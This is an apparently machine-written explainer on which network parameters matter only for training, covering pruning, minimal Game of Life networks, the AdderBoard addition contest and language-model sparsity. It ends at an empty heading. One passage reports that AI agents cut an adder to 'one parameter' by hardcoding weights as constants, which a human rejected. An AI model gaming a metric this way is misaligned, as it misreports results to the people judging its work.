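# Parameters Needed for Learning but Not for the Final Computation

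## What does it mean for a parameter to be needed only for learning?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which are set by training on examples. Engineers have known since about 1990 that they can delete many of a trained network's weights and still get nearly the same answers from it. Frankle and Carbin (2018) report in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that deletion after training can remove over 90 percent of the weights without harming accuracy, but that the resulting smaller networks are usually hard to train from the start. Some weights therefore seem to be needed for learning but not for what the network ends up computing.

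### How a network learns

The simplest networks in this field have one layer of neurons between input and output. Each neuron multiplies the inputs by its input weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is relu, which leaves a positive number as it is and turns a negative one into zero, so relu(3) = 3 and relu(−3) = 0. The network then multiplies each neuron's result by an output weight and adds everything together. With a single input x and m neurons it computes

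f(x) = a₁·relu(w₁x) + a₂·relu(w₂x) + … + aₘ·relu(wₘx)

where the w's are input weights, the a's are output weights and m is the width. (Most networks also add a constant, the bias, inside each neuron. The examples below do without it.) Practical networks stack many layers, and the transformers behind today's language models contain other kinds of component as well, but their weights too are just numbers for training to set.

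Training requires a loss, a single number for how badly the network is doing. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) sets out the usual formulation, in which the target function is unknown and the loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones on a list of examples, each an input with its correct output. Gradient descent repeatedly calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply, then adjusts all the weights a little to lower it. Most practitioners use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates these slopes from a few examples at a time.

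The weights start at random values because two neurons that began with identical weights would change in the same way at every training step and stay identical. Two runs on the same data therefore start with different weights and may end with different ones.

The loss is like the height of a landscape with one dimension for every weight. Gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point, so it can stop at a local minimum, a setting of the weights from which no small change lowers the loss, even when a far better setting exists.

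### What a network can represent and what training finds

A network can represent a function if some setting of its weights computes that function. The minimal network for a function is the smallest network of a given architecture that can represent it. Even when weights that compute the function exist, gradient descent from a random start may not find them.

Parity, which is whether a string of bits has an even or odd number of ones, shows how large the gap can be between what a network can represent and what it can learn. Transformers with layer normalization, a step that rescales the values inside each layer, can represent parity but in practice fail to learn it. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) attributes this failure to how little of the parameter space encodes parity. Flipping any bit of an input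 changes its parity, but a randomly initialized transformer almost surely computes a function whose output, for many long inputs, hardly changes when one bit is flipped. The parameter settings that encode parity therefore have zero volume. The proof covers only random settings, such as those at the start of training, but in the paper's experiments the same bias persisted after training.

In *The Difficulty of Training Sparse Neural Networks*, Evci, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019) found the same split in ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They deleted connections from a trained network, gave the remaining ones fresh random values and trained again. The result was clearly worse than the network that deletion had produced, although both used exactly the same connections. Training did not reach the better solution, even though the loss fell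 the whole way along the straight line to it from the random starting point.

### The two tests

Pruning means removing weights, neurons or layers from a network, usually after training. A mask m is a list with a 0 for each weight to remove and a 1 for each weight to keep. Multiplying the weights θ by m, entry by entry, gives the pruned network f(x; m⊙θ).

With that notation, the claim that a group of weights is "needed only for learning" comes down to two tests.

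- **Removal test:** take the trained weights, apply the mask, and check that f(x; m⊙θ) still computes what f(x; θ) computed.
- **From-scratch test:** apply the mask before training, start the remaining weights at fresh random values, and train. The removed weights mattered for learning if this network fails where the full network, under comparable training, succeeds.

Weights were needed only for learning if the trained network still computes the same function after they are removed, but training fails if they are missing from the start. If the network also trains well without them, they were redundant.

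The comparison with the full network is essential because a small transformer's failure at parity is evidence of missing weights only if a larger one succeeds. The fresh random values matter too. In their best-known experiment, Frankle and Carbin instead reset the surviving weights to their original starting values, and some of the resulting networks, the "winning tickets", trained well.

"Still computes what it computed" can also mean more than one thing. Strictly, it means that the outputs are exactly equal on every possible input. Most experiments check only for nearly unchanged accuracy on a set of test examples, and two networks can have the same accuracy while making different mistakes. "After training" is not sharply defined either. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) gave that name to a sudden shift to correct answers on unseen inputs, long after the network has fitted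 its training examples. A mask that does no harm before such a shift may do harm after it, or the other way round.

Merely redundant weights are common. In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) studied structured pruning, which removes whole channels, the counterpart of neurons in image networks. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, one pruned network scored 93.41 percent after further training of the weights it kept. The same pruned architecture scored 93.62 percent when trained from random weights, so learning had not depended on the missing channels.

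However, whether the removed parameters seem necessary for learning can depend on how the network is pruned, the dataset, and the length of training. When Liu and colleagues pruned individual weights instead of channels, training from scratch mostly kept up on the smaller datasets but fell behind on ImageNet. One slimmed network on ImageNet, with inherited weights, ended 1.23 percentage points below the full network. When it was trained from random weights for as many passes through the data as the full network, it ended 2.75 points below, but with a longer run it ended 0.21 points above. Someone who saw only the shorter run would have concluded that the deleted channels were necessary for learning.

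### Tasks with a known minimal size

Nobody knows the smallest network that can handle photographs or text, so much of the research uses tasks with a known small solution. In the teacher-student setup, one network learns to reproduce the outputs of another whose size is known. Because the teacher already computes those outputs, a network of its size must be sufficient. Another common task is sparse parity, in which the input has d bits and the network must learn whether an odd or even number of a particular k of them are on, without being told which k. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, note that once the k bits are known, the width needed to compute the answer depends on k and not on d. The main difficulty is finding those bits. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) therefore treats width as a training resource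 that can be traded against the amount of data.

Teacher-student experiments also show that the from-scratch test yields a success rate, since each random start is a new attempt. *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues, 2026) defines the learnability of a teacher as the probability that a student reaches the lowest possible loss, averaged over random starts and random training data. The optimizer (the rule for taking steps) and the ratio ρ = N/M of student neurons to teacher neurons are held fixed. The paper estimates this probability by training many students on one teacher and counting those whose loss falls below 10⁻¹⁸.

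Among teachers of equal size, students did best when the teacher's neurons were as different from one another as possible and worst when they were very similar. Students also succeeded more often, with no neurons added, when training used larger steps for the output weights or smaller steps for the biases. Extra neurons that one optimizer requires may therefore be unnecessary with another. A claim that a network "needs 20 neurons to learn" is incomplete unless it also specifies the teacher and the optimizer.

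The test also doesn't have to pick out any particular weight. Suppose four neurons can compute a function and training is reliable with eight. If any one of the eight is removed before training, the remaining seven will probably be enough, so no single neuron is indispensable. But if four are removed, training often fails. Reliable training therefore needs extra neurons, but it makes no sense to ask which of the eight are the extra ones.

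Some experiments support this view. *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks* (2021) builds on the finding that training can succeed when all the network's weights are kept but can change only in a limited number of randomly chosen combinations. Training often still reaches high accuracy if the number of combinations exceeds some threshold. Random combinations favour no weight over another, so success here depends on the number of independent directions in which the weights can move.

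### Why "unnecessary" does not mean "can be deleted"

The removal test is to set some weights to zero and see whether anything changes. It can give the wrong answer, as a very small example shows. A single neuron with input weight 2 and output weight 3 computes the function 3·relu(2x), and wider networks can compute exactly the same function.

| Network | Formula | Output at x = 1 | Output at x = 1 after deleting one neuron | How to shrink it |
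|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | 3·relu(2x) | 6 | 0 | Already minimal |
| Two copies | 1·relu(2x) + 2·relu(2x) | 6 | 4 or 2 | Keep one copy and give it output weight 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Added cancelling pair | 3·relu(2x) + relu(x) − relu(x) | 6 | 0, 5 or 7 | Delete both members of the pair |

In the network with two copies of a neuron, one copy is unnecessary, but deleting either one changes the function unless its output weight is added to the other's. In the network with the cancelling pair, four of the six weights are unnecessary, but setting any one of the six to zero changes the output. Someone who checked the weights one at a time would therefore conclude that all six were essential.

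A weight's size is no more reliable as a guide to whether the final computation needs it. If the pair were 10·relu(10x) − 10·relu(10x), a method that removes the smallest weights first would begin with the 2 and the 3, which produce the entire output.

In *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks*, Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026) identify these two constructions, splitting an output weight among copies of a neuron and adding neurons whose contributions sum to zero, as the only ways to widen a layer without changing its function if we assume nothing about the fixed function inside the neurons. In *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, Farrugia-Roberts (2023) gives a procedure that provably reaches the minimal network for networks with one hidden layer that use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, instead of relu. The procedure first removes neurons whose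 input weights are zero and moves any constant they contributed into the output. It then merges neurons with matching input weights and biases by adding up their output weights, and finally removes the merged neurons whose output weight is now zero. The merging has to come before this last step because the neurons in a cancelling pair start with output weights of 1 and −1, so neither looks removable.

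Real training rarely produces exact copies. Farrugia-Roberts shows that it is NP-complete to decide whether slightly adjusting the weights would let the network shrink to a given size, so no known method for deciding this is fast in every case.

Relu allows a stranger kind of surplus. Take two inputs and let the target be simply x₁. Two neurons suffice, because relu(x₁) − relu(−x₁) = x₁. Four neurons can do it like this:

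½·relu(x₁ + x₂) − ½·relu(−x₁ − x₂) + ½·relu(x₁ − x₂) − ½·relu(−x₁ + x₂)

The first two terms add up to half of x₁ + x₂, the last two to half of x₁ − x₂, and the sum is x₁. This network has twice as many neurons as it needs, but no two are copies, no pair cancels, and deleting one or more of them changes the function. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) proves that a linear target like this one has infinitely many such solutions at every width of four or more. Reaching the minimal network requires changing the neurons' directions, which a mask cannot do.

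The same difficulty arises in research on circuits, which are small parts of a network that researchers claim carry out particular behaviours. Researchers often test such a claim by ablation, which means switching a component off or fixing its value to see what changes. Ablating one neuron of a cancelling pair changes the output, even though the network could compute the same function without the pair.

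### Two senses of "overparameterized"

Writers on this subject use "overparameterized" in different senses. Sareen and colleagues, like Tsikouras and colleagues, call a network overparameterized when it is wider than the minimal network that can compute the function. *Statistical physics for artificial neural networks* (2025) applies the word to a network with more parameters than data points. A related usage applies it to a network that can fit every training example perfectly. Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026), in *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, distinguish two independent thresholds, one set by the task and the other by the dataset.

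A network can meet one definition without meeting the other. The three-neuron network in the table, trained on a thousand examples, has far fewer weights than data points but is three times as wide as it needs to be. A single neuron with two weights, trained on one example, has more parameters than data points but is minimal for 3·relu(2x).

Comparing the number of parameters with the amount of data helps explain whether a network can fit that data. Suppose a network has D parameters and there are N examples with q output numbers each. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective* gives the result that, for almost every dataset, the settings with zero loss either do not exist or form a surface of D − qN dimensions, so each example removes q dimensions of freedom. This result doesn't tell us how small a network could compute the same function. Since that is what matters for the difference between learning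 and computing, "overparameterized" here means having more parameters than the minimal network that computes the same function, unless otherwise noted.

The distinction matters in practice for large language models. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) compiled figures for 257 models. Among those that use all their parameters for every token (a word or fragment of a word), the median number of training tokens per parameter was about 6,800 for models with under a billion parameters, 1,040 for those with one to ten billion, and 210 for those with ten to a hundred billion. These models are far from overparameterized relative to their training data, but they may still be much larger than the smallest network that could compute the same function.

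## How much bigger must a network be to learn a function than to compute it?

A minimal network for Conway's Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, is easy to construct by hand. Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, built one with 25 weights. They then trained 64 networks of the same shape from random starting weights, and only 3 learned the task.

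### A 25-weight network for the Game of Life

Each cell of the grid is either alive (1) or dead (0), and its next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are alive. If exactly three are alive, the cell will be alive. If exactly two are alive, it keeps its current state. Otherwise, it will be dead.

Because the same rule applies everywhere on the board, a convolutional network suits the task. Such a network applies one small set of weights, called a filter, at every position, so the number of weights doesn't depend on the size of the board. Springer and Kenyon's network has two filters, each covering a cell and its eight neighbours. If N is the number of live neighbours and c is the cell's own state, the filters compute

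A = relu(N + 0.1c − 3)

B = relu(N + c − 2)

and the next layer computes relu(B − 10A). B is positive when there are enough live cells, and A cancels it when there are too many.

| Cell now | Live neighbours | A | B | relu(B − 10A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dead | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dead | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Alive | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alive | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Alive | 3 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
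| Alive | 4 | 1.1 | 3 | 0 |

The two filters each have nine weights and a bias, for a total of 20 parameters. The layer that combines them has two weights and a bias, which brings the total to 23. A last layer with one weight and one bias feeds a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that pushes the output close to 0 or 1. To predict the board n steps ahead, Springer and Kenyon stack n copies of the 23-parameter block, so the network has 23n + 2 parameters.

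This network is minimal only among conventional ReLU networks, which can't express the rule with fewer layers or filters. A reviewer of the paper pointed out a smaller design, but it uses an unusual function that turns the neighbour count directly into 0, 1 or −1.

Springer and Kenyon made the networks larger by multiplying the number of filters in each layer. For each size, they trained 64 networks with Adam, a popular variant of SGD, on a million random boards of 32 × 32 cells. The fraction of live cells on a board ranged from none to all. A run counted as a success only if the network learned the rule perfectly.

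| Steps ahead | Weights in the minimal network | Minimal networks that succeeded | Width at which over half succeeded | Weights at that width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 3 of 64 | 3 times the minimum | 85 |
| 2 | 48 | None | 4 times the minimum | 453 |
| 3 to 5 | 71 to 117 | None | Not reached at up to 24 times | – |

The multiples of width understate the difference in the number of weights. When two neighbouring layers both become four times as wide, they have sixteen times as many connections between them. A two-step network at four times the minimal width therefore has more than nine times as many weights as the minimal one.

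With only 64 runs, the true success rate of the minimal one-step network could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 13 percent. It is also unclear how the gap grows with the number of steps. At large widths, the four-step networks did better than the three-step ones, which Springer and Kenyon had not expected. They suggest this could be noise or an artefact of the data, or that difficulty might stop rising after three steps.

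### How close must the starting weights be?

Springer and Kenyon also took one random start that had led to a solution, changed it slightly, and trained again. Flipping the sign of a single randomly chosen weight made about 20 percent of 128 runs fail. The success rate fell below half only when they flipped four to six signs. Adding a random amount between −0.25 and 0.25 to every weight made about 36 percent of runs fail.

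Springer and Kenyon conclude that minimal networks are very sensitive to their starting weights. They explain the benefit of width by the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a wider network is more likely to contain a small part with a lucky start. But the networks also tolerated some changes to a good start. With four signs flipped, around half the runs still succeeded, compared with about 5 percent from fresh random starts. Good starts seem to lie near other good starts, at least around the one they tested.

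The finished solution was more fragile. After a single sign flip in the trained network, about 90 percent of runs failed to recover when training resumed.

Nye and Saxe (2018), in *Are Efficient Deep Representations Learnable?*, earlier tried a similar approach on two functions with known efficient networks. One was the parity of 16 to 128 bits, which a deep network can compute with a tree of comparisons between pairs of bits. They set the correct weights by hand, added random noise and then trained the network. Training returned to the solution when the noise was small, but failed when there was as much noise as in an ordinary random start.

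They then fixed at zero every weight that is zero in the hand-built solution, so the network had the same connections as that solution and training only had to find their values. Training now tolerated more noise, but still failed from typical random starts.

Nye and Saxe also studied the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. Computing it directly takes about n² multiplications for n numbers, but the fast Fourier transform needs only about n log n. They used a network without any nonlinear function between its layers, which let them calculate the loss as if they had infinite training data. They also added a penalty that favoured small weights. Training still found the efficient solution only when it started nearby. From farther away, it ended in networks where setting even the smallest weights to zero increased the error.

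A shortage of data therefore can't explain the failure. Nye and Saxe showed that training misses efficient solutions, but they did not try wider networks, so they did not show how many extra parameters would make training reliable.

### Better training data

Changing the training boards can also help minimal networks learn more often, without adding weights. Springer and Kenyon tried boards with a fixed fraction of live cells. With 35 percent of cells live, the minimal one-step network succeeded in 14 percent of runs, about twice the rate at 40 percent and three times the rate at 30 percent.

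"It's Hard for Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life" suggests that the best training boards start with about 38 percent of their cells alive, because that fraction leaves the most cells alive after one step. Such boards contain many cells with two or three live neighbours, the cases that decide between life and death. On very sparse boards, a network can get almost every cell right by predicting that all of them will be dead.

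Bibin and Dereventsov (2024), in *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning*, designed a single training board by hand. They filled one quarter of it with informative patterns and reflected that quarter horizontally and vertically, so that the network would be trained on each pattern in several orientations. They compared this board with a stream of random boards by training minimal networks 100 times in each setting. Their networks lack the final sigmoid layer, so they have 23 weights per step.

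The designed board made only a modest difference for one-step networks but a large one for some two-step networks. It raised success from 15 to 68 percent for two-step networks that used tanh instead of relu after the filters and were trained with Adam. The equivalent relu networks succeeded 2 percent of the time on both kinds of data. None of the minimal networks tested learned to predict three or more steps, whatever the optimizer or data.

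### Better activation functions

A neuron's activation function is the fixed function inside it, such as relu or tanh. In *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, Ahmed and Davis (2026) tried ten activation functions in the minimal one-step network. This table gives eight of the results.

| Activation function | What it does to its input x | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
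| Relu | Keeps positive x, turns negative x into 0 | 0 of 16 |
| Tanh | Follows a smooth S-curve from −1 to 1 | 0 of 16 |
| Leaky relu | Keeps positive x, multiplies negative x by a small fixed number | 4 of 16 |
| Absolute value | Drops the minus sign | 8 of 16 |
| SiLU | Resembles relu, but is smooth and dips slightly below 0 | 15 of 16 |
| Square | Gives x² | 15 of 16 |
| PReLU | Works like leaky relu, but training sets the multiplier | 124 of 128 |
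| Trainable quadratic | Gives a + bx + cx², with a, b and c set by training | 128 of 128 |

PReLU did even better when Ahmed and Davis trained fewer of its parameters. They froze the five weights after the filters at their random starting values, which left 23 trainable parameters, and all 128 runs succeeded. (The network still contains 28 parameters, so it isn't smaller than the relu network.)

Ahmed and Davis started with half the cells alive and joined the opposite edges of the board, so their setup differs from Springer and Kenyon's. But the results for relu are compatible, because if the true success rate were 3 in 64, there would be a nearly 50% chance that sixteen runs would all fail.

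Part of the improvement comes from making the rule easier to represent. A cell will be alive exactly when N + c/2 is 2.5, 3 or 3.5, so the sum is within ½ of 3 when the cell should live and at least 1 away when it should die. One filter followed by an absolute value or a square is enough to tell these cases apart. PReLU can do it too, since a multiplier of −1 turns it into an absolute value. With these functions, the two-filter network has twice as many filters as it needs, so its success doesn't show that minimal networks can learn Life.

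Relu, leaky relu and tanh are a fairer test because they never decrease as their input grows. For a dead cell, the output must be 0 with two live neighbours, 1 with three and 0 again with four. A single filter followed by such functions can't produce an output that rises and then falls, so the minimum is still two filters.

Even so, some of these minimal networks learn the rule in more than half of training runs. When Ahmed and Davis fixed PReLU's multiplier at 0.25 and trained the other 25 weights, 59 percent of 128 runs succeeded. Trained with Adam on random boards, Bibin and Dereventsov's 23-weight networks succeeded in 89 percent of runs with tanh and 24 percent with relu. For one step of Life, then, most of the gap that Springer and Kenyon measured comes from relu and how they trained it.

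Relu has a weakness in such a small network. Its slope is zero for every negative input, so if a neuron's input is negative on all the training examples, gradient descent doesn't change that neuron's weights. A wide network can lose a few neurons this way, but a network with only two filters needs both. Leaky relu has a nonzero slope for negative inputs, which may be why it does better. Ahmed and Davis emphasize smoothness and the ability to both rise and fall. Those properties may help, but they can't be necessary, because leaky relu has neither.

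The activation function doesn't fully explain the results either. Tanh succeeded in none of Ahmed and Davis's 16 runs but in 89 of Bibin and Dereventsov's 100. Bibin and Dereventsov used tanh only after the filters, left out the sigmoid layer and searched for a good learning rate (the size of the training steps) for each optimizer, while Ahmed and Davis used one learning rate throughout. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters most.

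Removing free parameters can even help a network learn to predict two steps. Bibin and Dereventsov compared a network that has separate weights for each step with one that applies the same 23 weights twice. With tanh, Adam and random boards, the network with separate weights succeeded in 15 percent of runs, and the one with shared weights in 44 percent. Sharing the weights builds in the fact that both steps follow the same rule.

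Nobody has closed the gap in this way for three or more steps. Ahmed and Davis tested only one step, and Bibin and Dereventsov's improvements stopped working after two.

### The contest to build the smallest adder

A public contest called AdderBoard makes the same comparison for addition. It began in 2026, when Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked two AI coding agents to train the smallest transformer that could add two 10-digit numbers with at least 99 percent accuracy. Claude Code's had 6,080 parameters, and Codex's had 1,644. He then opened the challenge to everyone, with one leaderboard for trained networks and another for networks whose weights people or AI systems had worked out directly.

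To qualify, a network must pass a test of 10,000 random sums and ten difficult cases. It must produce the answer one digit at a time, using general-purpose code that contains no instructions for addition. Entrants in the trained category may design the architecture and choose the training examples, but the training algorithm must also work on other problems.

By April 2026, the smallest trained network on the leaderboard had 62 parameters and the smallest hand-coded one had 10. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) describes a trained network with 57, though the April leaderboard lists only his earlier 67-parameter version. The hand-coded record fell to five parameters in October. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reports that an AI agent designed this network in eight minutes and that the network got all 10,010 test sums right.

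### What counts as a parameter?

These totals depend heavily on the counting rules. When a network uses the same parameter in several places, which is called weight tying, AdderBoard counts it once. It counts position codes, the numbers a transformer uses to represent where each digit stands, only if training sets them.

Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* describes a rival contest with a stricter rule for counting parameters. Paradigm, an investment firm, also counts tied weights once, but it includes frozen parameters and most other stored numbers. Zarechnev's network has ten frozen numbers, four for the positions of the digits and six zeros for the positions of two separator symbols. If the network stored these as parameters, its total would rise from 57 to 67 under Paradigm's rule.

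The effect can be larger for hand-coded networks. The designer of a 36-parameter network explains in *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* that the total would be 95 if he counted every non-zero weight. He adds that it could be made almost arbitrarily small if he counted only distinct values and treated a sequence such as the digits 0 to 9 as free. Ganesan's agents instead cut their adder to "one parameter" by rewriting four of its weights as constants in the program. Ganesan rejected the trick and restored the count to five.

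Parameter counts also don't measure how much information a single number can hold. The 36-parameter network uses attention, which lets a transformer take a weighted average over earlier symbols. Each digit gets a tenth of the weight of the one before it, so the average encodes the whole sum as one number. The network then picks out the digits of that number from left to right.

This requires at least 11 decimal digits of precision. Standard 32-bit numbers offer only about seven, so the network uses 64-bit numbers. Its designer doubts that gradient descent could learn this method, because the network's very large internal values would make training unstable and because almost nobody trains with 64-bit numbers. AdderBoard's hand-coded entries prove that an architecture can represent addition, but ordinary training would be unlikely to find some of the methods they use.

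### How a 57-parameter network learned to add

Zarechnev, who credits the AI model Claude as co-author, reached 57 parameters by shrinking a 242-parameter design in twelve steps. After training each version, he looked for weights that had become unnecessary, built a smaller architecture without them and trained it from scratch.

For example, the 74-parameter version had a row of three weights that training had left close to zero, so he removed it. In an earlier version, training had placed the ten digits on an ellipse so nearly round that he could replace it with a circle, which takes one fewer parameter. In the last step, he reused a single block of ten weights for three jobs. The smaller networks still learned to add, so the parameters he removed were redundant.

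Zarechnev couldn't have found the final design by removing parts in any order. Sharing one set of normalization weights gave only 61.5 percent accuracy in a 170-parameter version but worked in smaller ones. He concluded that he had to retest every restriction at each new size.

Some of the savings also came from building information into the design instead of storing it in trained weights. The 74-parameter network had learned four values that set where the digit positions lie on a spiral. Zarechnev replaced them with fixed values, two of which were close to the learned ones. The count of 57 parameters therefore leaves out much of the network's information about the structure of addition.

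The training data was another obstacle, because only about one random pair in two billion has a carry that starts in the last digit and passes through every other digit, as in 9999999999 + 1. Zarechnev's solution was a curriculum, a planned change in the examples during training. It begins with shorter numbers and many sums that involve long carries. According to the code page, published under his user name evindor, 80 percent of the early examples are heavy in carries, and their share falls steadily to zero between training steps 15,000 and 45,000.

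An earlier curriculum used fewer carry-heavy examples and withdrew them whenever accuracy was high enough. Accuracy then dropped, the examples returned, and the cycle repeated. Only about one in ten random starts succeeded with that curriculum at 75 parameters, while all three reported starts succeeded with the new one at 74. Three runs is a small sample, but at the old success rate all three would succeed only about one time in a thousand. The network was no larger, so the improvement must have come almost entirely from the training examples.

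Zarechnev names only one random start from which the 57-parameter network learned. This proves that training can succeed at this size, but it is less clear how often it does.

The contest's history gives reason not to treat any such number as a minimum for learning. Several entrants saw accuracy collapse below about 800 parameters, according to AdderBoard's page, but later entrants trained networks less than a tenth of that size.

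### Why the ratio of 1.43 did not last

Zarechnev calls the difference in size between trained and hand-coded networks the "discoverability gap". The smallest hand-coded networks he knew of had 36 to 40 parameters, and he divided the trained network's 57 parameters by 40 to get a ratio of 1.43. By April, the hand-coded record had fallen to 10 parameters, which raised the ratio to 5.7. Ganesan's five-parameter network raises it to 11.4, although the trained network has not changed.

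The higher figure isn't a better measure of how many extra parameters learning requires, because the record hand-coded networks have different architectures from Zarechnev's. A more suitable architecture can need far fewer parameters whether or not anyone trains it. Liu, in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, estimates that a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one digit to the next, could do the task with fewer than ten parameters.

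To measure how many parameters are needed only for learning, someone would have to find the smallest set of weights that can add correctly in Zarechnev's architecture, with the same counting rules and numerical precision. The Life experiments came closer to this because they compared hand-built and trained networks of the same shape.

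## How much of a trained network can be removed?

AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, has 61 million weights. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015), Han, Tran and colleagues deleted 89 percent of them, and the network's error rate on ImageNet stayed at 42.8 percent. They also removed about 93 percent of the weights in VGG-16, a later network with 138 million.

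Han and colleagues spent 173 hours retraining AlexNet after the deletions, compared with 75 hours on the original training. Their result therefore depends on how well retraining could adjust the remaining weights, as well as on how little the deleted ones contributed, so it doesn't show that nine in ten weights were idle.

### How pruning works

Pruning after training usually follows five steps:

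1. Train the full network.
2. Give every weight a score that estimates how much its removal would raise the loss.
3. Set the lowest-scoring weights to zero and keep them there.
4. Retrain the remaining weights, starting from their current values.
5. Return to step 2, until the network is small enough or its accuracy begins to fall.

Han and colleagues used the simplest score, a weight's magnitude (its size regardless of sign). In 1989, LeCun, Denker and Solla had proposed a more careful score, Optimal Brain Damage, which also uses the curvature of the loss, or how sharply the loss rises as a weight moves away from its trained value.

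*Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (2020) sets out the two assumptions behind the score. The first is that training has converged, so the slope of the loss is zero. Changing a weight by a small amount δ then raises the loss by about ½hδ², where h is the curvature for that weight. Deleting a weight w changes it by −w, so the estimated increase in loss is ½hw². The second assumption is that weights don't interact, so the increase from deleting one doesn't depend on what happens to the others.

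Magnitude and Optimal Brain Damage can disagree about which weight to delete:

| Weight | Curvature | Magnitude | Optimal Brain Damage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | ½ × 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.0125 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 | ½ × 2 × 0.2² = 0.04 |

Given two weights, 0.2 and 0.5, magnitude pruning removes the 0.2 because it is smaller. In this example, Optimal Brain Damage removes the 0.5 instead, because the loss is so flat in that direction that deleting it should do less than a third as much damage as deleting the 0.2.

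The assumption that weights don't interact fails for the duplicated neuron described earlier, 1·relu(2x) + 2·relu(2x). Suppose the loss is half the squared error and relu(2x)² averages 1 over the data. Optimal Brain Damage then estimates that deleting the first output weight would raise the loss by 0.5 and deleting the second would raise it by 2. But deleting the first leaves the loss unchanged if the second rises from 2 to 3.

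Optimal Brain Surgeon, which Hassibi and Stork introduced a few years later, takes this into account. It scores each weight by the damage that deleting it would cause after the best adjustment of all the other weights, and then makes that adjustment. *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a test on the parity of two bits, in which Optimal Brain Surgeon was better at finding the right weights to delete than Optimal Brain Damage or pruning by magnitude.

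The drawback of Optimal Brain Surgeon is that it needs a curvature value for every pair of weights, and AlexNet has nearly two quadrillion pairs. Removing the smallest weights requires no extra calculation, and retraining can repair some of the mistakes this method makes.

Han and colleagues measured how much steps 4 and 5 contribute. Without retraining, they could delete half of AlexNet's connections without losing accuracy. Accuracy began to drop when about a third of the connections were left, or about a tenth if they retrained. One round of deletion and retraining reduced the network to a fifth of its size with no loss of accuracy, and repeated rounds reduced it to a ninth.

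Most of the deleted weights came from AlexNet's last three layers, which connect every neuron to every neuron in the layer before. These layers held about 59 million of the network's 61 million weights and kept only about a tenth of them, so the overall figure of nine in ten removed mainly reflects these layers. The first layer kept 84 percent of its weights.

### Scattered zeros in language models

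Retraining a large language model takes a lot of computation, so many methods stop after step 3. They delete weights in one shot, using a small sample of text to decide which ones. *SparseGPT* (2023) introduced a method of the same name that applies the idea of Optimal Brain Surgeon to one layer at a time, so it doesn't need the curvature for pairs of weights in different layers. The method deletes some of a layer's weights and adjusts the others so that the layer's outputs on the sample text change as little as possible.

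A simpler method, Wanda, scores each weight by multiplying its magnitude by the typical size of its input. This score is closely related to the one used in Optimal Brain Damage. If the loss is the squared change in a layer's output, the curvature for each weight is proportional to its mean squared input, so both scores rank a neuron's weights in the same order.

Researchers often judge pruned language models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 5 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. *SparseGPT* reports deleting around 100 billion weights from the two largest open models of its time with little effect on accuracy. But magnitude pruning raised perplexity above 100 when it removed 40 percent of the weights from one model and 60 percent from the other.

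*The Sparsity Whisperer* (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) improved on SparseGPT with Whisper, a method designed to preserve the differences between a layer's outputs for different inputs. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks for four of Meta's Llama models, without retraining.

| Model | Unpruned | 50% of weights removed | 65% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.2% | 48.6% | 39.7% |
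| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5% | 53.5% | 39.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 65.2% | 63.0% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.6% | 66.0% | 56.0% |

Larger models lose less performance at the same sparsity, but all four models perform worse at 50 percent. The loss also depends heavily on the score used to choose which weights to remove. Removing half the weights of Llama 3.1 8B raised its perplexity from 5.8 to 7.6 with Whisper and to 151 with magnitude pruning.

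Higher sparsity requires retraining. Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, removed 90 percent of the weights of Llama 2 7B in 32 stages and trained a small share of the remaining weights after each stage. Perplexity rose from 5.5 to 21, compared with 463 when they removed the weights in the same number of stages without training.

At 50 percent sparsity, pruning in stages worked no better than pruning all at once. At 90 percent, pruning in a single step gave a perplexity of 34, and pruning in four steps lowered it to 22.

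A perplexity of 21 is far better than SparseGPT's 1,369 at the same sparsity, but the model is still badly damaged. Its average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60 to 39 percent, and the models that magnitude pruning ruined scored about 33 percent. No method in these comparisons comes close to matching the AlexNet result on a language model.

### Do models trained on more data tolerate less pruning?

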